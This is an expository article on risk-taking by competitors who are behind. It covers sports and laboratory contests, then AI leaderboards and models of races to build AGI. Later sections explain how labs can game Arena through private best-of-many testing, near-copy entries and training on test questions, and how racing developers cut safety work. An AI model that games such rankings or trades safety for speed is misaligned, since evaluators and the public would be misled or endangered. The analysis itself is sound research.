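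A chief executive who is behind could lose his job as well as the award if a gamble fails. *Interlocked Benchmarking* (2025) finds that a company's standing among the other companies where its directors serve helps predict whether the board will force out its chief executive, even after accounting for the company's own performance.

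## Sports and laboratory contests where risk choices can be seen

Studies of funds and companies usually infer risk from returns, which also depend on markets and luck. In some sports, researchers can see how much risk a competitor chooses before anyone knows the result. *Risk-taking dynamics in tournaments* (McFall and Rotthoff, 2020) examines the second shot on par-five golf holes, where players often have to choose between a daring shot and a conservative one. In match play, two golfers compete hole by hole, and losing a hole by four strokes counts the same as losing it by one. *Risk taking in competition* (Ozbeklik and Smith, 2017) uses 579 professional matches in this format to study how risk-taking depends on the score, the number of holes left and differences in ability. In laboratory contests, experimenters can also set the odds, the prizes and the number of rivals.

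### Weightlifters just behind the leaders

Weightlifters announce each weight before they try to lift it. They get three attempts at the snatch, in which they raise the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which takes two. An athlete's score is the sum of the heaviest successful lift of each type, so a failed attempt adds nothing.

Suppose a lifter has lifted 150 kg and can next try 153 kg, with a 60 percent chance of success, or 156 kg, with a 30 percent chance. Either attempt adds 1.8 kg to the score on average, but the result of the heavier one varies more. A lifter who needs 2 kg to pass a rival should try 153 kg, and one who needs 5 kg should try 156 kg.

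Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used the announced weight to measure risk-taking. Their data cover 41,550 attempts at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. An athlete's rank typically changed by several places during a competition, so the researchers could compare the same athlete's choices at different ranks on the same day. The table shows how much more weight an athlete announced at each interim rank than when in first place, after accounting for the previous attempt.

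| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight announced, compared with first place |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 8th | 0.81 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Weightlifters took the most risk when they were in sixth place, and below 17th place their risk-taking did not differ significantly from the leader's. A second method, which accounts for the effect of earlier lifts on an athlete's rank, gives the same pattern but a larger peak. By that estimate, an athlete announced a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier when in sixth place than when in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

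In the simple two-person model, a trailing competitor takes as much risk as possible however large the gap, but the benefit depends on the gap's size. In the sales contest between Ann and Ben, raising Ben's standard deviation from 5 to 20 increases his chance of winning by 3.7 percentage points if he is 1 unit behind, 23.5 points if he is 10 behind and only 2.6 points if he is 40 behind. If gambling has a separate drawback, it may be worthwhile only when the gap is moderate. A lifter far from the medals faces such a drawback, since a failed attempt may mean finishing 18th instead of 15th. Genakos and Pagliero likewise attribute the decline in risk-taking to the shrinking chance of catching the leaders.

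The prizes also seem to matter. The two largest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where only the athlete in third has a medal to lose.

Leaders chose lighter weights but were also worse at lifting them. Athletes were at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Genakos and Pagliero think it unlikely that leaders try less hard, and suggest that pressure harms their performance. Someone who saw only the results could wrongly conclude that the leaders failed because they had chosen weights that were too heavy.

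### Leaders who can copy a gamble

Luck affects each weightlifter independently, so a leader cannot protect a lead by copying a rival's gamble. Nieken and Sliwka created contests in which copying could protect a lead. Two players simultaneously chose between a safe and a risky option, and the correlation between their risky results could vary.

When the players' gambles are independent, the trailing player should gamble and the leader should play safe. If both gambles always have the same outcome as each other and don't change a player's score on average, each player should gamble half the time, so that the other cannot predict the choice. When the leader is 10 units ahead and the gamble has a standard deviation of 20, the trailing player's chance of winning falls from 31 percent with independent gambles to 15 percent with shared outcomes.

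The participants' choices mostly fit the theory. This is especially useful evidence about leaders, because a fund manager who takes more risk while ahead could be copying a rival, making a mistake or enjoying risk.

### More rivals and closer rivals

Biathlon combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting. Skiing fast just before shooting saves time but makes it harder to aim, and every missed target brings a penalty. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) measured risk by how fast athletes skied the last stretch before the final round of shooting. They confirmed that athletes who skied this stretch faster missed more shots.

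In their model, working faster raises the best result a competitor can achieve, but it raises the average loss from mistakes by the same amount, so the average result stays the same. Large losses are rarer than small ones. Suppose an athlete speeds up, and the standard deviation of the result rises from 2 units to 4. Against a rival who is sure to finish 1 unit above the athlete's average, the athlete's chance of winning rises from 39 to 53 percent. Against a rival who is sure to finish 3 units below that average, it falls from 92 to 83 percent.

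The model predicts more risk-taking when there are more competitors and when they are closer together. Gürtler and colleagues found both patterns in races where everyone is on the course at once and athletes know their positions. Athletes skied faster before shooting when more rivals were within a few seconds of them, and when the nearest rivals were closer. Athletes who reported in a survey that they liked risk also skied faster, but accounting for this did not change the main results. Speed reflects effort as well as risk, so it is harder to rule out that nearby rivals simply made athletes put in more effort.

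Laboratory contests can leave out effort. In *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) gave each participant 100 boxes and let them choose how many to open. One box held a red chip and the rest held green chips. Anyone who found the red chip lost all their green chips and paid a small penalty. In one version, the player with the most green chips won the prize. In the other, each player's chance of winning was proportional to their number of green chips. The 178 participants played in groups of two or eight.

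| How the contest chose a winner | Players | Predicted number of boxes | Average number opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance proportional to chips | 2 | 25 | 36.3 |
| Chance proportional to chips | 8 | 38 | 34.8 |
| Most chips wins | 2 | 45 | 37.7 |
| Most chips wins | 8 | 61 | 51.0 |

Spadoni and Potters found that adding rivals increased risk-taking only when the player with the most chips won. It had no effect in the proportional version, partly because players in two-person contests took much more risk than theory predicts. They conclude that people are especially likely to take more risk when a contest has many players and small differences in performance decide the winner.

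The average number of green chips is highest when a player opens 50 boxes. Opening the predicted 61 would therefore lower this average in exchange for a better chance of finishing first. Players in groups of eight opened 51, so they took more risk than players in pairs but gave up almost no chips on average.

### Gambling when it lowers the chance of winning

Unlike many of these experiments, the contest in *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) gave participants no good reason to gamble. Each of 192 students in Stavanger started every round with 100 units and could bet any number of them in a lottery that paid four times the bet with a 20 percent chance and nothing otherwise. Whoever had the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize, with ties broken at random, and the units had no other value.

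The best bet is always zero. If three of four contestants bet, the one who bets nothing wins when all three lose, which happens 51 percent of the time. Someone who bets more than everyone else wins only 20 percent of the time. If nobody bets, each has a 25 percent chance of winning.

This remains true if the lottery pays ten times the bet. Such a lottery doubles the money bet on average, but it still pays off only one time in five, and a large average gain doesn't help a contestant who needs only to finish first.

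The students played 15 rounds. In some groups, they learned after each round how many units the winner had.

| Contestants | Told the winner's total | Lottery pays | Average bet | Bets of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 4 times the bet | 17.8 | 63% |
| 4 | No | 4 times the bet | 36.7 | 28% |
| 4 | Yes | 4 times the bet | 50.5 | 20% |
| 4 | Yes | 10 times the bet | 52.1 | 18% |

Students bet more when they faced more rivals and when they were told the winner's total, although neither made betting worthwhile. The size of the lottery payout made almost no difference to their bets, which suggests that they were trying to win the contest and not just to collect units. Eriksen and Kvaløy suspect that people follow a rule of thumb that winning requires risk.

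The news about winners helped some students and misled others. Students were more likely to bet nothing after seeing a winner who had exactly 100 units and so had probably not bet. But the more units the last winner had, the more the others bet in the next round, possibly because the announcement showed them a successful gamble but none of their rivals' failed ones. In the groups with the news and the smaller payout, students who never bet zero raised their average bet from 67 units in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five.

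This experiment shows that people may gamble in a contest even when the prizes give them no reason to. But it had no version without rivals, so some of the betting may have been for fun, as Embrey and colleagues suggested about their own students. It also does not test how trailing competitors behave, because nobody started a round behind.

### A calculated gamble or a dislike of falling short

A trailing competitor may gamble because it improves the chance of a prize. Another possible reason is that people judge a result against a reference point, such as a target or a rival's score, and feel anything below it as a loss. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, use a standard formula for this. If x is the result and r is the reference point, the result has a value of

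(x − r)^α if x is at least r, and −λ(r − x)^α if x is below r.

Because λ is greater than 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion. The number α is at most 1. When it is below 1, each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before, which can make people below the reference point willing to gamble.

Suppose λ is 2 and α is one half. A person chooses between a sure 10 and a coin toss for 0 or 20, and compares the result with what someone else earned.

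| The other person's earnings | Value of the sure 10 | Average value of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | −0.30 |
| 18 | −5.66 | −3.54 |

The person takes the sure 10 when the other person earned 5 and the coin toss when the other person earned 18. The money on offer is the same in both cases, so someone who cared only about their own money would make the same choice each time.

Nishihata and Otani studied reference points in amateur bench press competitions, using 246,521 observations of lifters who each had three attempts. They took each lifter's current rank as the reference point. Lifters must declare their next weight within about a minute of an attempt, before they know how some of their rivals will do. Lifters chose about 0.45 kg more on the second attempt, and 0.41 kg more on the third, for each extra kilogram by which the next-higher rival's expected attempt exceeded their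 own best lift so far. The figures for the next-lower rival were 0.11 and 0.06 kg. The gap also depends on how well the lifter has done, so these figures don't measure responses to rivals alone.

The pattern could arise even if lifters had no special dislike of falling short. In Nishihata and Otani's model, lifters take more risk because it helps them gain or keep a place, as in an ordinary tournament. A lifter should choose a weight just above the lower rival's to avoid being overtaken, even if λ is 1, meaning that losses hurt no more than gains please. The exponent α has no effect because the model considers changes of only one place in the ranking, and one raised to any power is one.

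The success rates are only slightly more informative. Lifters who would be overtaken if they failed were 3.3 percentage points more likely to succeed on the third attempt, while those trying to overtake someone were 3.8 points less likely to. Nishihata and Otani consider this consistent with loss aversion, which would make lifters try harder to keep a place than to gain one. But a lifter without loss aversion may also try harder to keep a place, because a successful attempt to overtake may not gain a place if the higher rival then lifts more. Loss aversion alone also cannot explain why trying to overtake lowered the success rate, and Nishihata and Otani suggest that lifters perform worse under pressure.

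The medal line in weightlifting has the same ambiguity, because there too the target is also the cutoff for the prize. A lifter in fourth place may take more risk because a medal is valuable or because fourth place feels like a failure.

Nishihata and Otani describe an experiment by Schwerter (2024) that separates the explanations by changing the target while leaving the person's own payoffs the same. Participants chose between lotteries after learning how much another person would earn, an amount their choices could not affect. Those who saw higher earnings took more risk. Since no prize depended on beating the other person, this is evidence that participants used the other person's earnings as a reference point.

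Golf offers a weaker test, because par, the number of strokes an expert should need on a hole, is a target with no prize attached. *A Birdie in the Hand* (2012) reports a survey of more than 2,100 recreational golfers, who were willing to take more risk when facing a bogey (one stroke over par) than when facing par or a birdie (one stroke under), even though a stroke adds the same amount to their total in each case. However, the questions were about hypothetical shots, and the survey did not measure how the golfers play in a tournament.

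These results show that a target can encourage risk-taking without a prize, but not how much the target contributes when there is also a prize. To measure that, an experimenter could show all participants the same rival's score and pay only half of them for beating it. Both groups would have the same target, so any difference in their risk-taking would come from the prize. Changing the rival's score in the group without a prize would measure the effect of the target.

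In ordinary investment experiments, people usually take less risk when they review their results more often, because they see more losses. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, found that this effect disappeared under tournament pay, and that people instead tended to take more risk with more frequent reviews.

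## AI leaderboards as rank-order contests

Companies that develop AI models, often called labs, compete for rank on leaderboards. A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by score on a common test or by users' votes. One of the best known is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to estimate a strength R for each model, assuming that model A beats model B with probability

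e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

It then converts the strengths into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

Arena awards no prize money, but *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that consumers, investors and technology companies treat its rankings as a credible sign of quality.

### How a leaderboard compares with a fund tournament

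| | Mutual funds | AI leaderboards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards near the top | Bonuses and new investor money often rise steeply | First place brings publicity, but many lower-ranked models also find users |
| Bad results | Appear in the fund's published returns | A lab can test versions privately and drop the weak ones |
| Interim ranking | Rivals can see it | Rivals can see the public ranking but not each other's private tests |
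| Cost of more variance | Low, because a manager only has to trade | High for a new large model, low for another version of a finished one |
| End date | Usually the end of the calendar year | None |

How steeply the rewards rise with rank is hard to measure. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, assume that the top model gets a disproportionate share of attention, traffic and later contracts. Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, suggest that the rewards are less concentrated. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled about 70 percent of the text in their data. Usage also became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026. A lab can therefore find many users without being first,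 although OpenRouter carries only part of all AI traffic.

Developers can also compete for many first places. Arena ranks models separately for tasks such as coding, and some customers compare only models they can download or afford.

Leaderboards have no end date, which weakens the case for a last desperate gamble. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models on most days of October 2026, so a lab that falls behind can try again with its next model. The lead can also change hands quickly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model reached first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead a day later. This is closer to Cabral and Anderson's endless race than to a fund manager's year-end deadline, though a product launch or fundraising round may give a lab its own deadline.

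### Why a large prize can favor noisy questions

Many AI leaderboards rank models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Haupt and colleagues ask how much weight each question should have when labs respond to the weights. In their main model, a single risk-averse lab is paid in proportion to its score, and noisy questions deserve less weight because the lab dislikes the risk they add. An appendix replaces this lab with two identical, risk-neutral labs in a Lazear-Rosen contest, where noisy questions can deserve more weight.

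Suppose that the benchmark has two unrelated items. A unit of effort on either item raises a lab's expected result on it by 1, and effort e costs e²/2. The score is the sum of the results, each multiplied by its weight v. Only the order of the two scores matters, so doubling every weight changes nothing, and the designer can set the weights so that each lab's score has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the scores then has a density at zero of 1/(2√π). A unit of effort on an item raises the score by v, so the Lazear-Rosen condition for each item becomes

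e = v × (W₁ − W₂) / (2√π).

Both labs put in effort, but users adopt only the winner's model. If a unit of improvement on an item is worth u to society, the best effort from each lab is therefore u/2. A larger prize spread can push the labs beyond that point. The designer can correct this by moving weight to the noisier item, which makes the ranking depend more on luck. Near ties then become less common, and the labs work less. Scaling down all the weights by the same factor would not help, because it does not affect who wins.

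If σ is the standard deviation of the noise on an item, the best weights lead each lab to choose

e = (u/2) / (1 + qσ²),

where q is the same for every item and depends on the prize spread. When q is positive, the noisier of two equally valuable items gets less effort and less weight. When q is negative, it gets more of both. Haupt and colleagues show that q becomes negative once the prize spread exceeds √π (about 1.77) times the standard deviation that the score would have if each item's weight were its value to society.

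The table applies this to two items, each worth 1, with noise of 1 on the steady item and 2 on the noisy one.

| Prize spread | Weight on the noisy item, relative to the steady one | Effort on the steady item | Effort on the noisy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 3.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, a spread of 3.96 produces the best effort, which is 0.5 on each item, while a spread of 6 would produce 0.76. Moving weight to the noisy item at a spread of 6 reduces each lab's total effort from 1.51 to 1.35, which wastes less effort but is still above the best total of 1.

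This result is about benchmark design and does not test risk-shifting, because neither lab is ahead and neither can change how variable its own results are. The labs respond to noise that the designer has chosen, just as Ann and Ben worked less when luck mattered more.

Some real benchmarks are much noisier than others. Haupt and colleagues compared a small model's chance of answering each question correctly across eight training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. After they accounted for difficulty, questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, were about three times as noisy as questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Leading models are far larger, and their results may vary more or less.

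### Publishing the best of several versions

Labs can take advantage of noise by choosing which results to publish. A lab that has nearly finished a model often has several variants that differ in the last stages of training. Suppose ten variants are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of s. The best of the ten scores will average about 1.54s above the mean. The gain is about 0.56s with two variants, 2.0s with 27 and 2.25s with 50.

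This gives the lab a convex payoff, because a good score helps it and nobody sees the bad ones. Doubling s doubles the average gain. The next table shows a lab's chance of beating a rival whose score is certain when the lab's variants average 10 points above or below that score.

| Lab's position | Standard deviation of its variants | Publishes one variant chosen at random | Publishes the best of ten |
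|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points ahead | 5 | 97.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 points ahead | 20 | 69.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 points behind | 5 | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| 10 points behind | 20 | 30.9% | 97.5% |

If the lab must publish a single variant without testing it first, more variance helps the lab when it is behind and hurts it when it is ahead, as in the two-person sales contest. Selective submission nearly removes the leader's reason for caution, because the leader can discard a variant that does badly. It also gives evenly matched labs a reason to want variance, because if each publishes the best of ten variants, the lab with the wider spread will usually win. A lab that tests many different variants is therefore not necessarily behind.

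The gain may reflect better models as well as luck. Suppose the variants' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and measurement error adds a standard deviation of 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and the highest of ten scores is on average 7.7 points above the mean. About 2.8 of those points are real and 4.9 are luck, so the chosen variant's score would tend to fall by about 4.9 points if Arena collected enough new votes on it.

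### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues collected records of Arena votes from January to March 2025 and identified the companies behind unnamed models. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had 16 more from Meta. They found no private variants from university labs. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

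To measure how much luck could help, researchers entered two identical copies of one model in a leaderboard under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95 percent margin, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the same point, concluding that the experiment does not show substantially different scores. But with that much noise, a lab that published the best of ten identical copies would still gain about 15 points, which could move it up several places.

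The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena replied that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrarily chosen variance. LMArena estimates that a lab testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. That figure implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points, half that in the experiment with identical copies. A difference in the number of votes could explain this, because quadrupling the votes halves the noise.

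LMArena's estimate covers only luck. LMArena considers any lasting gain a real improvement and says that a good benchmark should help labs find their best model. This is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want, but otherwise repeated testing will favor the variant that best suits those voters. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and found that more Arena data raised the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not apply to Arena itself.

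Private testing can supply such data because companies receive conversations from tests of their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received about 30 percent.

LMArena denies favoring large companies. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large labs test more because they develop more models. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena sells evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached annualized revenue of $100 million.

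Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 on Arena from the one it released for download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it would tighten its rules.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that gets a score through early release on the site to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. A company also cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

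But labs may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, had the same rules. Arena has therefore adopted neither of the two main remedies that Singh and colleagues proposed, which were to publish every score and to limit each company to a few private variants, such as three at a time. New votes gradually remove the luck from a winning score, but the lab may already have benefited from the publicity of a high rank at launch.

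### Entering near-copies in public

A company can benefit from luck even if every score is public. Hays and colleagues study what happens when a company openly enters several copies of the same model and cares only about its best rank. Each copy receives its own votes, so each is another chance at a lucky score. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect.

If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of finishing first. If one company enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36 percent. A copy also changes the competition for the other models, which now face it in some votes. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when each pair of models receives many votes.

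Copies are useful only to a company that could realistically either win or lose, because a few more lucky votes will not lift a model that is far behind into first place or change the result for one that is certain to win.

Hays and colleagues estimated the benefit of adding copies with simulations based on Arena's scores on January 1, 2026. In the simulations, some models rose by seven or more places after a company added a single copy. The largest gains were in specialized rankings with few votes and among models with closely packed scores. Scores near the top are so close that the first-ranked model won only 58 percent of votes against the twentieth, a gap of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place.

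Under You-Rank-We-Rank, a proposed remedy, each company would rank its own models when it submits them. If a model then scored higher than any model its company had ranked above it, Arena would lower its score to the lowest score among those higher-ranked models. Suppose a company enters two identical copies and ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1052 and B scores 1069, B's score falls to 1052. If the scores are reversed, A keeps its 1069. Either way, the company's best score is the one A earned. Since the company had to choose A before seeing any votes, the second copy gives it no extra chance of a lucky result.

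Hays and colleagues prove that this rule nearly removes the benefit of copying when there are enough models and votes. If companies rank their models correctly, the rule also never increases the largest error in the scores. But a company may have a reason to rank them incorrectly. Suppose its best model is available only through the company, and a slightly weaker one is free to download. If the company ranks them truthfully, an unlucky low score for the first could keep the second from taking the top place among downloadable models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard. To limit the harm from companies' mistaken rankings, they also suggest applying it only to scores whose margins of error overlap. Arena's current policy does not include the rule.

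### When labs work on the same weaknesses

A trailing competitor gains most from a bet that the leader has not made, but a shared leaderboard can lead labs to build similar AI models. In a model by Raman and colleagues, labs divide their investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and each tries to raise its average chance of winning a vote. If all labs are equally good at turning investment into each capability, there is an equilibrium in which they build AI models with the same strengths. If their advantages differ enough, they may specialize. In one example with two labs, each is four times as productive as the other in one capability and invests only in that one.

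Raman and colleagues found that labs tended to catch up in categories where they trailed. Using Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026, they compared each lab's improvement in a category with how far it had been behind the best rival. A lab that had been 10 points further behind improved by 4.8 points more with its next release, and their checks suggest that measurement error alone does not explain this. But some differences between labs lasted. Relative to what would be expected from their overall strength, Anthropic's models were consistently weaker in the English category and Cohere's were consistently stronger in creative writing.

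The gap between the first and tenth models on Arena shrank by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. In the contest models, a smaller gap means a lab that is behind can catch up with a smaller gamble or with ordinary improvement, so it has less need for a large risk. But the same amount of luck also moves a model more places, which makes selective submission and copying more rewarding. Raman and colleagues do not show that the leaderboard caused labs to converge, and the labs in their model compete for average win rate instead of first place.

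A lab can also catch up without a gamble by training its model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a lab would have to train on to reach first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model would have to be trained on 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages scores, and on 22 if it averages the share of rivals each model beats on each task. Under the first rule, a huge gain on one task can make up for small deficits on several others, while under the second a model gets no further credit on a task once it has beaten every rival. These figures measure how vulnerable each rule is and don't show how often labs cheat.

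Models with similar scores may still differ in how useful they are. For example, two models could be nearly tied on an index that averages many tests, yet far apart on the tasks a particular customer pays for. The lab whose model is weaker on those tasks would then be nearly level with its rival on the index but behind on the tasks, and its incentive to take risks would depend on which comparison it cared about.

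### Do labs that are behind take more risk?

None of these studies shows that trailing labs choose riskier training methods or releases. Raman and colleagues measure how much labs improve, not how variable their results are. Singh and colleagues count private variants but do not test whether labs use more of them when behind. Google was among the heaviest users of private testing in early 2025, months after its models had twice reached first place.

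Arena's records could support a better test. Researchers could compare how many private variants each lab tested, and how widely their scores varied, when the lab was leading and when it was behind, much as Genakos and Pagliero compared the same weightlifter's choices at different ranks. They would need to account for the stage of development, because a lab may test more variants before a major release whatever its rank. They would also need the scores of variants that labs decided not to release, since the published scores are mostly those of the successes.

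## Falling behind in AI development races

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. A lab that loses a race to build it may not get a second chance, whereas a lab that loses first place on a leaderboard can enter another model a week later. In most models of AGI races, the first developer to finish gets a large and lasting prize. Developers can finish sooner by doing less safety work, but if the finished system causes a catastrophe, it harms both the leader and those behind.

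Skipping safety tests differs from Ben's pursuit of large customers, which made his sales more variable but no higher on average. A lab that skips the tests will certainly move faster, but it accepts a chance of disaster. Because the shortcut adds speed as well as risk, we can't infer whether the leader or the laggard will take it just from the fact that risk helps those who are behind.

### Risk to oneself and risk to everyone

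If a lab's failure would hurt everyone and not just the lab itself, rivals bear part of the harm from its shortcuts, and the lab is also exposed to theirs. If the rivals' work carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe whatever the lab does, everything the lab might gain is worth 30 percent less on average, but its best choice is the same as it would be without that risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives an extreme version of this argument. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone.

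Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

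These results compare industries with few firms to industries with many, not leaders to laggards. Each firm in the model decides only once, so no firm falls behind partway through.

The cancellation argument applies only to danger that a lab cannot change. Speeding up also adds danger, which can deter a lab from doing it.

### When teams know how far apart they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, report 2013, journal article 2016) presents an early and much-cited model that distinguishes stronger teams from weaker ones. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It is also the prize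 spread, the difference between the payoffs for winning and losing when the AI works.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-strongest team and e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. The table uses an enmity of 0.5.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
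|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, the trailing team could overtake only by cutting its safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20 percent chance of a working AI. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 percent chance of getting 0.5, an expected payoff of 0.2, so overtaking would leave it worse off. If the leader were more careful, the trailing team would do better by overtaking.

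All the danger therefore comes from the leader, and it is greatest when the second team is close behind. Nobody ever uses the trailing team's AI, but that team has to be ready to cut safety even further than the leader, because otherwise the leader could relax. Cutting safety is much like effort in Lazear and Rosen's contest, where competitors also work hardest when a close finish is likely.

The answer changes if each team knows only its own capability, c. Each team then chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is enmity. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2. The weaker team cuts safety more because it will probably lose, so it rarely bears the consequences. This is close to the usual reasoning about competitors who are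 behind. But the strongest team still wins, so low safety causes a disaster only when every team is weak.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if all capabilities are public.

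*International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, a laggard cuts corners on safety if the rivals are highly adversarial and it is fairly close to the leader. If the rivalry is milder or the laggard is much less capable, it does so only after catching up. The weightlifters likewise took the most risk when the leaders were still within reach.

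### Leaders who pause and followers who race

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot respond to each other as the race unfolds. Two models from 2026 allow such responses. In the first, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two identical firms advance at the same speed until one stops for good. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and ends when both firms stop.

A firm gains from continuing if its profits grow faster than the danger accumulates. If another month of development would raise its profits by 3 percent while its rival stood still, and the chance of catastrophe that month is 2 percent, it continues. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the two rates are equal, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

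If the firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes. If they learn this faster, but still imperfectly, they eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second. The firms are level until one stops, so the model explains why level firms keep racing, but not how a firm that is behind behaves.

Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), has a leader and a follower. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Catastrophe is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge.

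They compare two patterns of behavior. In one, both firms always race. In the other, the follower races whenever it is behind, and the leader may wait for the follower and for safety knowledge to catch up. Once the firms are level and safety knowledge has caught up, both firms advance only as fast as that knowledge does.

Which pattern is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, only constant racing is stable if the effective rate of catastrophe is below 0.5, only the cautious pattern is stable above 1, and both are stable in between. Suppose the rate is 0.9 and the leader is level with safety knowledge and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will slow down after catching up, the leader waits. If the rival will race regardless, waiting is worth 0.3396 and racing 0.3448 per unit of the leader's current profit, so the leader races. Even under the cautious pattern, the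 leader keeps racing if safety knowledge is too far behind, because waiting would take too long.

The follower is therefore at least as fast as the leader in both patterns, but it adds no danger until it catches up. Its speed still affects the danger indirectly, because a leader has less reason to wait for a slow follower.

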